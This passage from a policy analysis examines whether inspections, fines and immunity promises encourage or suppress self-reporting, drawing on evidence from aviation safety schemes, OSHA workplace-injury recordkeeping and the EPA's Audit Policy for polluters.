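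Between 2006 and 2008, the pilots' programmes at Delta, American and US Airways lapsed after unions and managers fell out, largely over when the company could discipline a pilot. American's programme had been running since 1994. The lapses show that a regulator's promise to waive penalties may not be enough. The FAA was still willing to waive its penalties, and pilots could still write to NASA, but an important channel closed because employees and managers did not trust each other. The lapses do not measure how much immunity matters, because a closed programme receives no reports, whatever pilots think of the protection.

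The number of reports is hard to interpret even in a working programme. Members participating in the Air Charter Safety Foundation's programme sent in 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, according to its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). The foundation suggests that winter weather, holiday traffic and better safety may explain the decline, but that falling participation may also have contributed.

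An increase in reports does not always mean that staff have become more candid. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) followed an unnamed safety-critical organisation with 1,400 employees for two years. At first, front-line staff had to report incidents to their line managers, who reprimanded or retrained them. About six months into the study, the organisation let staff report confidentially to a safety team of fellow operators. Staff then filed more reports, and the reports became more detailed and relevant.

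Under the old system, people had confessed surprisingly readily. Staff knew that others would probably expose an incident, so they quickly admitted to an error and accepted a reprimand, which spared them harder questions. One employee recalled, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and said that the line manager had encouraged this. When detection is likely and punishment is certain but mild, one would expect people to report incidents but leave out important information.

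After the change, staff told the researchers that they reported more mainly because they felt they could make a difference. The absence of punishment was their second reason. Dekker and Laursen studied only one organisation, and employees may have been inclined to praise the change because the researchers were closely involved with the new safety team. But the finding fits the Danish and American cases, where reporters gained a trusted recipient and regular feedback as well as immunity.

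### Just culture in European law

Safety specialists call the principle behind these schemes "just culture". EU Regulation 376/2014, which governs the reporting of safety events in civil aviation, defines it as a culture that does not punish people for acts in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The psychologist James Reason wrote in his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide that organisations judge people culpable for only around 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events.

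The regulation took effect in late 2015, and reports have since risen in several countries, but it also changed what people must report. Belgium's air traffic control provider received 62% more reports in 2016 than in 2015, and skeyes' *Safety culture* attributes the increase partly to the wider list of reportable incidents. By 2025 the provider was receiving 20 times as many reports as 15 years earlier and recorded no serious incidents, according to newmobility.news' *One million flights, zero serious incidents in Belgian skies* (2026). Norway's reports rose from 148 in 2007 to 7,424 in 2017. Greater honesty alone can't plausibly explain a fifty-fold rise, so new rules or easier reporting must have contributed.

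Surveys avoid this problem by asking people directly whether they have kept quiet. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compares 539 pilots based in Europe with pilots in an earlier Australian study:

| | European pilots | Australian pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted their airline's just culture | 84% | 57% |
| Had failed to report, or had underreported, safety information | 33% | 53% |

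The paper leaves open whether the law contributed to the more favourable European result. European law defines just culture and Australian law did not, but the two groups also differ in their airlines, unions and national habits. Both surveys cover reports to the airline, not to the regulator, and their figures give the share of pilots who had ever withheld something, not the share of events that went unreported.

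Among the European pilots, 84% said they trusted their airline's just culture and 33% had withheld information, so at least 17% must have done both. That is more than half of those who had withheld information. Some may have come to trust their airline only later. Others presumably had more ordinary reasons for keeping quiet, such as tiredness at the end of a shift or doubt that anyone would act on the report.

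In *Procedural justice for all*, Woodlock (2022) surveyed 187 licensed aircraft maintenance engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal. He asked, among other things, how often they worried about legal consequences when writing a report. This "legal anxiety" had almost no relation to how much the engineers supported the rules and the authorities. Their support was much more closely related to how fair they thought the reporting process was.

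That result is only indirect evidence against a suppression effect, because an engineer may support the rules and still leave an embarrassing detail out of a report. Woodlock also asked the engineers to rank their reasons for reporting, and they put fear of the legal consequences of not reporting last, behind professional duty and the duty to obey the law. This ranking suggests that the penalty for not reporting did little to motivate them, but it doesn't show whether fear of punishment for reporting held them back.

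The differences between countries are more worrying. Among the Portuguese engineers, 34% said they never used their employer's reporting system, compared with 3% in Norway and Sweden. The Portuguese were also about five and a half times as likely as the Swedes to worry about legal accountability when they submitted a report. All three countries apply the same EU regulation, but each has its own criminal law and courts, and Woodlock notes that public trust in legal institutions is lower in Portugal. The survey covered only three countries and had a response rate of 19%, and many other national differences could explain the correlation. Still, we would expect this pattern if a promise in EU law reassures people only where they trust the national authorities to keep it. The European Commission found in 2021 that 11 member states had not named the body that the regulation requires them to put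 in charge of protecting reporters.

### When the airline itself has to report

Almost all of this evidence concerns individuals, many of them reporting on systems that other people had designed. A company that reports its own violation can spread a fine across its shareholders, have lawyers review the report, and weigh reporting against the cost of grounding its aircraft. The Danish rules covered one kind of organisation, certified airports, but reports on airport occurrences made up only about 1% of the total in 2002.

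The closest test for companies is the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which has let airlines avoid fines since the 1990s. An airline must report a violation before the FAA learns of it by other means. The violation must be inadvertent, and the airline must stop it immediately and agree with the FAA on a lasting fix. The FAA then closes the case with a letter instead of a fine, so deterrence depends on the FAA enforcing these conditions.

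In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for fatigue cracks on 46 of its Boeing 737s. The programme's rules required it to ground the planes until it had inspected them. Southwest kept flying them for about another week, making 1,451 flights, and the FAA supervisor who oversaw its maintenance accepted the disclosure anyway. Inspections later found cracks in several of the planes. Two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress, and in 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million. Southwest settled for $7.5 million the following year.

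Southwest did report the missed inspections, which was the programme's purpose, so the case doesn't prove that immunity for companies fails. The failure came afterwards, when the regulator didn't insist on the repairs required for immunity. The case also doesn't show how much Southwest would have disclosed if it had expected a fine.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found in a 2008 review of the case that the supervisor had grown too close to the airline and that the FAA had accepted repeated disclosures without making sure Southwest had dealt with the underlying cause. He recommended that inspectors verify an airline's remedy, check whether it had disclosed the same problem before, and get a second manager's approval before accepting or closing a case. A 2009 audit of the employee programmes similarly warned that unclear rules on which events to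 exclude could turn ASAP into an amnesty. The audit also found that the FAA was collecting too little of the programmes' data to spot national trends, so it was giving up penalties in exchange for information it often didn't use.

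## Do inspections and fines lead employers to hide workplace injuries?

Most of the evidence from aviation is about individual pilots and controllers. In the United States, employers themselves keep the records of workplace injuries, and researchers can check those records against hospital and insurance data.

### How an injury reaches the regulator

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in about half of the US states and approves state agencies to do so in the rest. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, employers must log every work-related injury or illness that needs more than first aid. They must also record how many days the worker spent away from work, on restricted duties or in a different job. About 83% of employers are exempt because they have fewer than 11 employees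 or belong to an industry with few injuries.

An injury can drop out of this record before any regulator is involved. The worker may not mention it, a doctor may treat it with first aid alone, or a manager may decide it wasn't related to work.

OSHA has also used the logs to choose which workplaces to inspect, so employers have had a direct reason to record fewer injuries. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, describe the Site-Specific Targeting programme, which ran from 1999 to 2014 and put the workplaces with the highest rates on a primary inspection list. In 2008 the list included those reporting at least 11 injuries per 100 full-time workers that led to days off, restricted work or a transfer. A plant with 200 full-time workers and 22 such injuries would just have qualified. If it had left one of them out, its rate would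 have been 10.5, and it would have moved to a secondary list that inspectors reached only after finishing the first. (A separate cutoff applied to injuries that caused days off.)

According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, when OSHA uses injury rates to choose which firms to inspect, it sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully and misses firms whose rates are low because their records are inaccurate.

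### The records check of the 1980s

OSHA had tried a more direct version of this in late 1981, when inspectors arriving at a plant began using its injury records to decide whether to inspect it. The policy didn't cover every state or industry, so Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries in Manufacturing*, could compare changes in reported injury rates after 1981 between plants that might face a check and plants that would not. Using four statistical models and data on 3,059 plants that OSHA had not inspected, they found that reported rates fell by 5–14% among the plants potentially subject to the check, other things equal.

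No one had inspected the plants, so the drop can't be the result of an inspector's advice or orders. But Ruser and Smith had only the reported rates, and a plant could also have stayed below the threshold by preventing injuries. A recession also began in 1981, and injuries tend to fall when factories cut overtime and stop hiring. The comparison between states and industries removes that effect only if the recession hit both groups about equally. On the other hand, plants with good records no longer had much reason to fear an inspection, so some may have spent less on safety, and a rise in real injuries would have masked some of the hiding.

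OSHA's fines for bad records seem to have had a larger effect, in the opposite direction. In the late 1980s the agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars each for poor recordkeeping. In his testimony to a congressional committee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) said that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. If the true number of injuries stayed about the same, these plants had previously left out more than half of the injuries they would have recorded after the fines. So enforcement probably reduced recording when OSHA used the records to pick its targets, and increased it when OSHA punished employers for leaving injuries out.

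Employers have faced little threat of OSHA enforcement over incomplete injury records. In the years GAO studied, OSHA annually audited the records of about 250 of the roughly 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries, about two years after the injuries occurred. In April 2012 a federal court effectively shortened the period in which OSHA could cite an employer for a recordkeeping violation, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021).

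Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, looked for signs that employers hid injuries under the later targeting programme. They checked whether an unusual number of workplaces reported figures just below the cutoff for inspection, and found no such cluster. But employers had to report before OSHA set that year's cutoffs, so those who wanted to avoid inspection couldn't have aimed just below the cutoff. They would have reported as few injuries as they dared, which wouldn't produce a cluster.

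Li and Singleton also compared workplaces on either side of the cutoff. An inspection reduced the rate of injuries involving days off, restricted work or transfers by about 20% in the following year, but they found no effect on the other injury rates. The rate that fell was the main one OSHA used for targeting, which is a little suspicious. Employers may have fixed the hazards behind the more serious injuries, or they may have learnt to classify fewer injuries as serious. Li and Singleton doubted that hiding explained the result, partly because inspectors who returned within a year rarely found recordkeeping violations, citing 0.32% of the workplaces above the cutoff and 0.35% of those below it. These low citation rates are evidence against hiding only if the inspectors checked the records carefully.

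### How many injuries do the records miss?

The national injury figures come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey that asks employers to copy out their injury logs. David Michaels, who headed OSHA from 2009 to 2017, cites the bureau's estimate that the survey picks up 40% to 70% of workplace injuries. The estimate followed a series of studies that found many injuries in insurance and emergency-department records that were missing from employers' logs. Kenneth Rosenman, a physician at Michigan State University who worked on one of those studies, put the share missed at about two-thirds, according to *GAO pressure on occ health to underreport*.

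Some of the missing injuries were never reportable. GAO notes that the survey left out government workers (14.7% of all workers in 1999) and the self-employed (another 7.3%). The bureau traced other mismatches to insurance claims for injuries that caused no days off work, and to claims that arrived after the end of the year.

Even injury lists that employers don't control can differ widely. Researchers in Illinois looked for work-related amputations between 2000 and 2007 in hospital discharge data, a trauma registry and claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2024), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance*, report that only 653 of the 3,984 cases appeared in more than one source, and only eight appeared in all three. An injury missing from one list was therefore not necessarily hidden.

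OSHA's own audits were much more favourable, finding that employers had recorded over 90% of cases correctly for 2003 to 2005. But the inspectors relied mostly on documents from the employer. They interviewed workers in only about half of the audits, and in 72% of those they interviewed fewer than the procedures recommended. Independent evidence on the data OSHA used for targeting is limited but somewhat better than for the BLS survey. Johnson and colleagues cite a comparison of 2003 figures with workers' compensation records that found differences but no systematic underreporting.

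Fear of inspection probably explains only part of the undercount, whatever its exact size. If the national survey captures 70% of injuries, and the threat of inspection cut the number employers logged by 14%, the top of Ruser and Smith's range, then the survey would have captured about 81% without that threat. The threat would account for about 11 of the 30 missing percentage points, and for a smaller share of the gap if the survey captures less than 70%. This is only a rough guide because the two estimates come from different decades.

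### Premiums, bonuses and confusion

GAO surveyed a representative sample of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialise in workplace health about what they had seen in 2008. More than a third said company officials or workers had asked them for inadequate treatment that would keep an injury off the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker from one clinic to another until someone certified that first aid was enough. Among all respondents, 53% had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries, and 47% had felt it from workers.

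These percentages are shares of practitioners, not of injuries, and only 15% of the practitioners thought the pressure had a major effect on the accuracy of the records.

The pressure had several sources, and most of them would remain if OSHA stopped inspecting:

- **Insurance.** An employer's workers' compensation premiums rise with its injuries.
- **Contracts.** In construction and some other industries, a high injury rate can cost a firm new work.
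- **Bonuses.** Some employers give prizes to workers at sites with few recorded injuries. Someone who reports an injury may lose the prize for the whole team.
- **Discipline.** Two-thirds of the practitioners had seen workers who feared punishment for reporting an injury. The same share knew of worksites that required a drug test after an injury, whether or not anyone suspected drug use.
- **Ignorance.** Two in five practitioners said that company officials' misunderstanding of the rules affected the records.

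The evidence on bonuses is suggestive. Among practitioners who had felt pressure from workers, 61% knew of a bonus scheme at a site where they treated people, compared with 41% of those who had felt none. But 72% of all practitioners also thought such schemes encouraged people to work safely, so a low reported injury rate at a site with a bonus could partly reflect fewer injuries.

Checking whether an injury is missing from insurance claims or from OSHA's log can separate some of these motives. An employer worried about premiums has to prevent the claim, since leaving the injury off the log doesn't lower its premiums. Premiums are therefore a poor explanation when a paid claim has no matching log entry. GAO's interviewees described record-keepers who wrongly believed they had to log an injury only if it qualified for compensation, but that confusion would leave out only uncompensated injuries.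 Fear of inspection, fear of losing contracts and carelessness could all explain why a compensated injury is missing from the log.

Bonuses and discipline act earlier, by discouraging workers from reporting injuries, so the employer may never learn of them. Reilly and colleagues cite an evaluation of a federal recordkeeping programme in which workers said fear of reprisal and discipline by their employer was among their main reasons for not reporting injuries. OSHA may contribute to that fear indirectly if a manager discourages reports to keep the site's injury rate below the inspection threshold, though the worker would still describe it as fear of the employer.

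### Inspections chosen at random

If inspections mainly led employers to hide injuries, the injuries in their logs would fall after a visit, but workers would still be getting hurt. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied this in California, where the state safety agency randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had been eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign of harm to the firms' sales, employment or survival.

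They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because an OSHA inspection does not change an employer's incentive to record those. They did not use OSHA's logs, because inspectors who find incomplete logs order employers to improve them.

Hiding injuries should mainly reduce small claims, because a manager can talk a worker out of claiming for a cut much more easily than for a crushed hand. Harvard Business School's *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012) reports savings on claims both above and below $2,000, and the reductions lasted for at least four years. These results are good evidence that the inspections prevented injuries. They aren't conclusive, because workers' compensation records are incomplete too, and a manager shaken by an inspection might discourage claims of every size.

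The design was also slightly weaker than a true experiment. According to a Department of Labor review, the researchers didn't know the full pool from which the state had drawn its random sample. They had to match each inspected firm with a similar one, and some of the matches may have been firms that inspectors had selected but never visited. The review rated the evidence as moderate but noted that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

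These results do not contradict Ruser and Smith's. The California agency chose firms by lottery, so a firm could not avoid inspection by keeping its recorded injuries low. Under the records check, a low rate could spare a plant the inspection. The California study also measured what happened after an inspection, whereas Ruser and Smith measured how plants responded to the possibility of one. A regulator that wants accurate records as well as safer workplaces would do well to choose at least some of its inspections at random.

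The federal targeting programme combined both approaches, since OSHA ranked workplaces by their reported rates and then often drew lots among those on the list. Johnson and colleagues used these lotteries to estimate that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, reports a weaker result from the analysis the researchers specified in advance. Serious injuries fell by about 4% at the workplaces OSHA actually inspected, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

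Hiding injuries is a bigger worry here than in California. The employers reported the injuries themselves, and inspectors told each one that OSHA had come because its injury rate was relatively high. A manager could easily conclude that reporting a lower rate next year would keep the inspectors away. The researchers tried to limit the problem by focusing on injuries that caused days off work, which employers are less likely to misreport than minor ones.

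### The duty to report severe injuries

Since January 2015, employers have had to tell OSHA within 24 hours about any work-related amputation, loss of an eye or admission to hospital. They already had to report deaths within eight hours. This reporting requirement is closer to the AI Act's rules on serious incidents than the log is, because the employer has to contact the enforcer directly and soon after the event.

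OSHA received 10,388 of these reports in the first year. It had expected 12,000 and believed that employers were failing to report "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries, according to Business Insurance's *OSHA says injury report tally falls short in first year*. Large employers had filed most of the reports, so OSHA thought that many smaller ones didn't know about the rule (quoted in Teamsters' *OSHA Injury Report Doesn't Give Whole Story*, 2016).

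Severe-injury reports didn't increase in the first few years. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018) counted 23,282 between January 2015 and April 2017, or about 10,000 a year. If ignorance of the rule were the main problem, one would expect reports to increase as news of it spread. But a small firm may go decades without an amputation, so few small firms would have learnt the rule from experience.

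Reilly and colleagues measured compliance directly in Michigan, where hospitals must separately report work-related injuries to the state. They found 1,366 amputations from 2016 to 2018 that employers should have reported. Employers had reported 575 of them, or 42%, and the share did not improve significantly over the three years. In a companion study, the same group found that employers had failed to report 56% of hospital admissions.

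Even 42% is probably too high, because some amputations would have appeared on neither list. Employers had reported 362 (31%) of the 1,153 amputations that the hospitals reported. If employers reported the same share of all amputations, the true total was about 1,830.

Michigan's safety agency inspected some of the workplaces after an employer's report and others after learning of the injury only from a hospital:

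| | Employer reported the amputation | Only a hospital reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Amputations | 575 | 791 |
| Inspections | 251 (44%) | 76 (10%) |
| Median time from injury to inspection | 25 days | 125 days |
| Inspected workplaces where the hazard was still unfixed | 50% | 70% |

Employers that reported an injury were more than four times as likely to be inspected as those that didn't. The average fine per inspection was $2,896. If that average was the same for both groups, the expected fine was about $1,260 for employers that reported and about $280 for those that didn't. The expected fine for not reporting would have been even lower where hospitals don't send in their own reports. The agency focused on severe injuries with correctable causes, so the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but an employer thinking only about fines had good reason not to report.

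The penalty for not reporting an injury was weak even when inspectors found out. They cited only 45 of the 76 employers in the hospital-only group for failing to report. At a home improvement centre, a worker lost two fingers in a conveyor, and 170 days later its chain and sprocket still had no guard. The employer was fined a total of $2,400 for the missing guard, a saw violation and the failure to report.

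Such small fines probably didn't frighten many large companies. Employers with at least 250 employees reported 68% of amputations, compared with 44% for medium-sized employers and 18% for those with 10 or fewer. This fits OSHA's view that small firms didn't know the rule. But it would also fit if large firms were more likely to be caught hiding an injury, since a large plant has more witnesses and often a safety department. Unions may both make employers more aware of the rule and make injuries harder to hide. Among the workplaces OSHA inspected, 93% of unionised employers had reported the amputation, compared with 74% of the others.

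One comparison does suggest that fear of enforcement discourages reporting. According to research that Johnson and colleagues cite, employers report amputations quite accurately in the BLS survey, which produces national statistics and isn't used to direct inspections. Michigan employers reported fewer than half of amputations to the enforcement agency. However, ignorance of the severe-injury rule could also explain the gap, because BLS asks employers for the survey information, whereas under the rule they have to know to call within a day.

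### Publishing the records

OSHA now publishes much of what employers report to it. In December 2024 it released details of more than 890,000 injuries and illnesses in 2023 at over 91,000 workplaces (*US Department of Labor announces release of detailed 2023 case data*, 2024), and it released the 2024 data in April 2025. Seyfarth Shaw's *OSHA Releases Severe Injury Report Tracker* describes a separate website where anyone can look up severe injuries by employer name.

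Michaels and a co-author argued in February 2025 that these data were an underused way to prevent injuries, according to George Washington University's *Analyzing New OSHA Data Sets Would Help Prevent Injuries/Save Lives* (2025). The American Public Health Association (APHA) reports that the two expect publication to improve safety through a "spotlight effect", by making employers more accountable. They also acknowledge that the data come mainly from employers. Publicity could lead an employer to prevent more injuries or to record fewer of them. In Denmark, reports from aviation halved after the press gained access to them.

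Publication may also affect how employers describe injuries. National Law Review's *OSHA's 2024 ITA Data* (2025) advises them to document injuries accurately and to remember that OSHA uses their descriptions. An employer could respond by writing a more careful account of what went wrong or a blander one.

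## Do inspections make polluters more or less willing to report themselves?

American employers must record injuries, but reporting environmental violations under the EPA's Audit Policy is voluntary. The policy, issued in December 1995, reduces fines for firms that find and report their own violations. It provides the most direct evidence on whether enforcement stops firms from reporting violations, because firms choose whether to report and the agency that receives their reports can fine them.

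### What the Audit Policy offers

An EPA fine generally has two parts. One punishes the violation according to its gravity, and the other recovers what the firm saved by not complying. According to the EPA's own summary of the policy, a firm that meets nine conditions pays none of the punitive part. To qualify, it must:

- have found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for checking compliance;
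- have found it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law required;
- disclose it in writing within 21 days;
- disclose it before a regulator would probably have found it, either alone or through a tip;
- correct it, in most cases within 60 days;
- take steps to prevent a recurrence;
- have had no closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five;
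- have caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and broken no existing order or settlement; and
- cooperate with the EPA.

A firm that meets every condition except the first, for instance because an employee found the problem by chance, still gets 75% off the punitive part of the penalty. In either case, the EPA can collect whatever the firm saved by not complying, so that firms can't profit by breaking a rule and then reporting it.

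The 21 days start when any employee has reasonable grounds to think that a violation may have occurred, which could be well before a manager hears of it. But the firm need only say that it "may have" broken the law, according to the EPA's guidance (2021). It can get the discount even for a violation it was legally required to report, because only the discovery has to be voluntary.

Suppose a plant saved $30,000 by skipping some waste tests. If caught, it would owe that amount plus a punitive fine of $200,000. If it reported itself, it would owe $30,000 with the full discount or $80,000 with the 75% discount. Ignoring lawsuits and other costs, reporting is cheaper on average than staying silent if the chance of detection is above about 13% (30/230) with the full discount, or about 35% (80/230) with the 75% discount.

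In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Stafford (2007) found that in 2001 regulators inspected only 3% of about 631,000 American sites subject to hazardous waste rules, and 15% of the sites that generated the most waste. The chance of eventual discovery may be higher because a violation can last for more than a year, but for a typical small site, staying silent would still look cheaper than reporting.

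Disclosure was therefore rare. Stafford counted 1,158 facilities of all kinds that disclosed a violation to the EPA in 2001, about one in every 1,000 that the agency regulated. Among the hazardous waste sites, the rate was one in 2,000. Most sites presumably had no violations to disclose or didn't know about them. Yet inspectors found violations at about a third of the hazardous waste sites they visited. Even if violations were only a tenth as common across all the hazardous waste sites, only about one violator in 65 would have disclosed.

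### The Coors audit and the state laws

Before the policy existed, a firm that audited itself had to guess how regulators would respond. The best-known example is Coors, the brewer that Colorado penalised over its own audit (Volokh 1997, *Carrots over Sticks*). The EPA had treated emissions from beer fermentation as negligible. Coors spent 18 months and $1.5 million studying its emissions and found that spilt beer was releasing 650 to 750 tons of volatile organic compounds a year, about 17 times more than anyone had thought.

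In July 1993 the Colorado Department of Health ordered Coors to pay a penalty of $1.05 million, plus whatever it had saved by not complying. The order listed 189 violations, of which 156 were essentially missing paperwork for sources of pollution that nobody had known about. Coors settled in February 1994 for a $100,000 fine and $137,000 for the savings. It also gave up 70 tons of pollution allowances and agreed to bring its plant into compliance within two years.

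Coors therefore paid less than a quarter of the original penalty. If the EPA's Audit Policy had existed and Coors had met all its conditions, it would have owed only the $137,000, at most $100,000 less than the state charged. But when Coors handed over its results, it could not have known that the state would be so lenient. A written discount removes that uncertainty, which may matter more to a cautious firm than the discount itself.

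Coors warned that the fine would discourage other companies from auditing themselves. It was hardly a neutral witness. Westword's *Pollution Absolution* quotes a Coors spokesman as saying that the company had supported a Colorado bill to protect audits since 1989, four years before the fine. (The spokesman was married to the lawyer who wrote the bill.)

Volokh, who also favoured such laws, cites a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. Nearly two-thirds of the companies that already audited themselves said they would do more if regulators dropped penalties for problems that companies found, reported and fixed. Companies had good reason to say so, because legislators were debating that change at the time. The companies that did no audits provide better evidence, and only 20% of them mentioned a fear that someone would use the results against them.

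Colorado passed its law in 1994. According to Creighton, a legal scholar who examined the first of these statutes, Oregon, Kentucky and Indiana passed theirs around the same time. The EPA had promised in 1986 not to ask routinely for audit reports, but companies did not think this gave them any certainty. By mid-1997 about 19 states had a law of this kind. Most combined privilege for the audit with immunity for violations that a firm voluntarily found, reported and fixed.

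The EPA objected that immunity would let firms keep the profits of breaking the law, and that privilege would make violations harder to prove. It could put pressure on the states because they run many federal environmental programmes on its behalf. In a 1998 opinion, the Colorado Attorney General noted the EPA's view that the self-audit law had left Colorado unable to run its water pollution permits properly. The EPA could also bring its own case if it thought a state had been too lenient, so a firm that confessed still ran some risk of a federal fine, even in a state with full immunity.

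### Who comes forward

Short and Toffel (2008) compiled a comprehensive data set on the policy's use. They found, in *Coerced Confessions*, that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently been through one of several kinds of enforcement. Immunity for what they disclosed also made them more likely to disclose.

The kinds of enforcement that affected self-reporting were inspections, prosecutions and the EPA's "compliance incentive programs", which single out an industry, a region or a type of activity. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, quote a letter from one of these programmes inviting small steel mills to report violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections". The letter also advertised the discount, so a mill that responded may have done so because it learnt of the discount, rather than because of the threat.

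An inspection can also lead to disclosure for reasons other than fear, if managers learn from it how to spot violations or head office responds by checking its other plants. Under the EPA's guidance, an inspection at one site doesn't automatically rule out a penalty discount at the company's other sites. An official can even suggest an audit, and the violations it finds may still qualify, so some of these "voluntary" reports were partly prompted by regulators.

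Stafford examined which hazardous waste sites disclosed a violation in 2001, taking into account their size, type, location and record over the previous five years. She estimated that a typical site, which regulators had not inspected in that time, had about a 0.02% chance of disclosing. An otherwise similar site that they had inspected was roughly twice as likely to disclose, as was one in a state that granted immunity from civil penalties. The largest waste generators were about seven times as likely to disclose as the typical site.

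An inspection in 2001 had no clear effect once she accounted for a firm's longer inspection history, and neither did being caught in a violation that year. Whether a firm is used to seeing inspectors seems to matter more than whether its latest inspection went badly.

Privilege laws had no detectable effect on disclosure in Stafford's data. She suggests this is because privilege makes an audit safer for a firm but gives it no direct reason to report what it finds. The firm could audit, fix the problem and tell nobody, which would help the environment but would not add to the count of disclosures. Regulators also inspected somewhat less in states with privilege laws, a pattern Stafford had already found in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (2005).

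The immunity result was weaker when Stafford repeated the analysis with only the 35,000 or so largest waste generators. The estimate was a little smaller and no longer statistically significant, though a history of inspections still made disclosure more likely. The smaller sample may explain the weaker immunity result, or large companies with many sites and good lawyers may care less about a state's promise of immunity that doesn't bind the EPA.

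Frequently inspected sites might also disclose more simply because they have more violations to disclose. Stafford acknowledges that she did not model the violations themselves.

### A study that found no effect

Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, avoided that problem by studying only violators. He compared two groups of 551 companies. The first was every company that disclosed a violation under the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000. The second was a random sample of companies that had not used the policy and that regulators had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. He found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, and concluded that regulators could do relatively little to encourage companies to report themselves.

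His choice of comparison group could have hidden an effect. Regulators catch more violations where they inspect more, so the companies they caught had probably faced more inspections than other violators. Suppose 10,000 companies have violations, and inspectors visit half of them often and the other half rarely. If frequent inspections double the share that disclose, from 5% to 10%, then 500 of the often-inspected companies disclose and 250 of the others do, so 67% of the disclosers are often inspected.

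Now suppose that, among the companies that stayed silent, inspectors catch 20% of those they visit often and 10% of those they visit less often. That is 900 often-inspected companies and 475 others, so 65% of the companies caught are ones that inspectors visit often. A researcher comparing the disclosers with the companies caught would see almost no difference in how often they are inspected, even though inspections had doubled the rate of disclosure.

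This can't be the whole explanation. Toffel and Short describe an earlier study in which Stretesky and Gabriel also compared companies that disclosed violations with companies that regulators had caught, but only for air pollution. Disclosure was more likely in industries and regions with many inspections. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. How often inspectors visit a company's neighbours and competitors gives some indication of its risk of being caught, but is less closely tied to whether they have already caught that company.

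| Study | Who was compared | Measure of enforcement | More disclosure with more enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and Toffel (2008) | Facilities that did and did not disclose | Recent inspection, prosecution or targeting | Yes |
| Stafford (2007) | Hazardous waste sites that did and did not disclose | Inspections over five years | Yes |
| Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) | Disclosing companies and companies caught by regulators (air pollution only) | Inspections in the industry and region | Yes |
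| Stretesky (2006) | Disclosing companies and companies caught by regulators | Inspections and enforcement actions | No evidence |

The unit of study also matters. Short, Toffel and Stafford studied individual sites, whereas Stretesky studied whole companies. If inspectors visit one plant and the company then reports a violation there, the connection is easy to see in data on plants. A company with 50 plants has an inspector at one of them most of the time, so the effect of a single visit is hard to detect in data on companies. Stretesky also found that large companies used the policy more. Large companies are inspected more too, which makes the effect of size hard to separate from the effect of inspections.

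On balance, the evidence suggests that inspections make polluters more likely to report themselves, though the effect is probably modest in absolute terms. None of the four studies found that inspections or enforcement made firms less likely to report themselves, which is what a simple version of the suppression claim would predict.

### How regulators treat firms that confess

A firm might also fear that reporting itself will attract more inspectors. The EPA has never promised that it won't, but Stafford found that firms were inspected less after they reported themselves, and so did Toffel and Short.

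Stafford estimated that a disclosure in 2001 cut a site's chance of an inspection in 2002 by four-fifths on average. The typical site's chance fell from 1.87% to 0.04%. For a typical site with a recent violation, it fell from about 15% to almost nothing, so firms with poor records had by far the most to gain from disclosing.

Toffel and Short found a smaller effect, and for different firms. They used air pollution records from 1991 to 2003 to study 688 facilities that had disclosed. They matched these with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections and violations, and the same enforcement record, in the two preceding years. Inspections fell by 21% at the disclosing facilities relative to the others. The drop was 27% at facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of a drop at those with recent violations.

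Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the two programmes. The air pollution facilities received about one inspection a year on average, so their inspectors knew them much better than hazardous waste inspectors knew sites they might never have visited. An inspector who is already convinced that a plant is bad may not change that opinion because the plant reports one violation.

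Stafford's method also relies on a doubtful assumption. To separate how disclosure affects inspections from how inspections affect disclosure, she assumed that state immunity laws affect inspections only by changing whether firms disclose. Guerrero and Innes, who studied industries in each state from 1989 to 2003, found that the most sweeping immunity laws were followed by more inspections. But Stafford checked for a direct link in her own data and found none. Still, Toffel and Short's comparison of similar facilities is easier to trust, and their estimated drop of about a fifth is more plausible than her estimate of four-fifths.

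Regulators seem to have had some justification for easing off. Toffel and Short found that after facilities reported themselves, inspections there became more likely to find no violations, and the improvement was larger than at matched facilities. Leniency towards firms that inspectors now saw as cooperative could explain this result, but the final version of the work, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also reported better environmental performance, which leniency alone would not produce.

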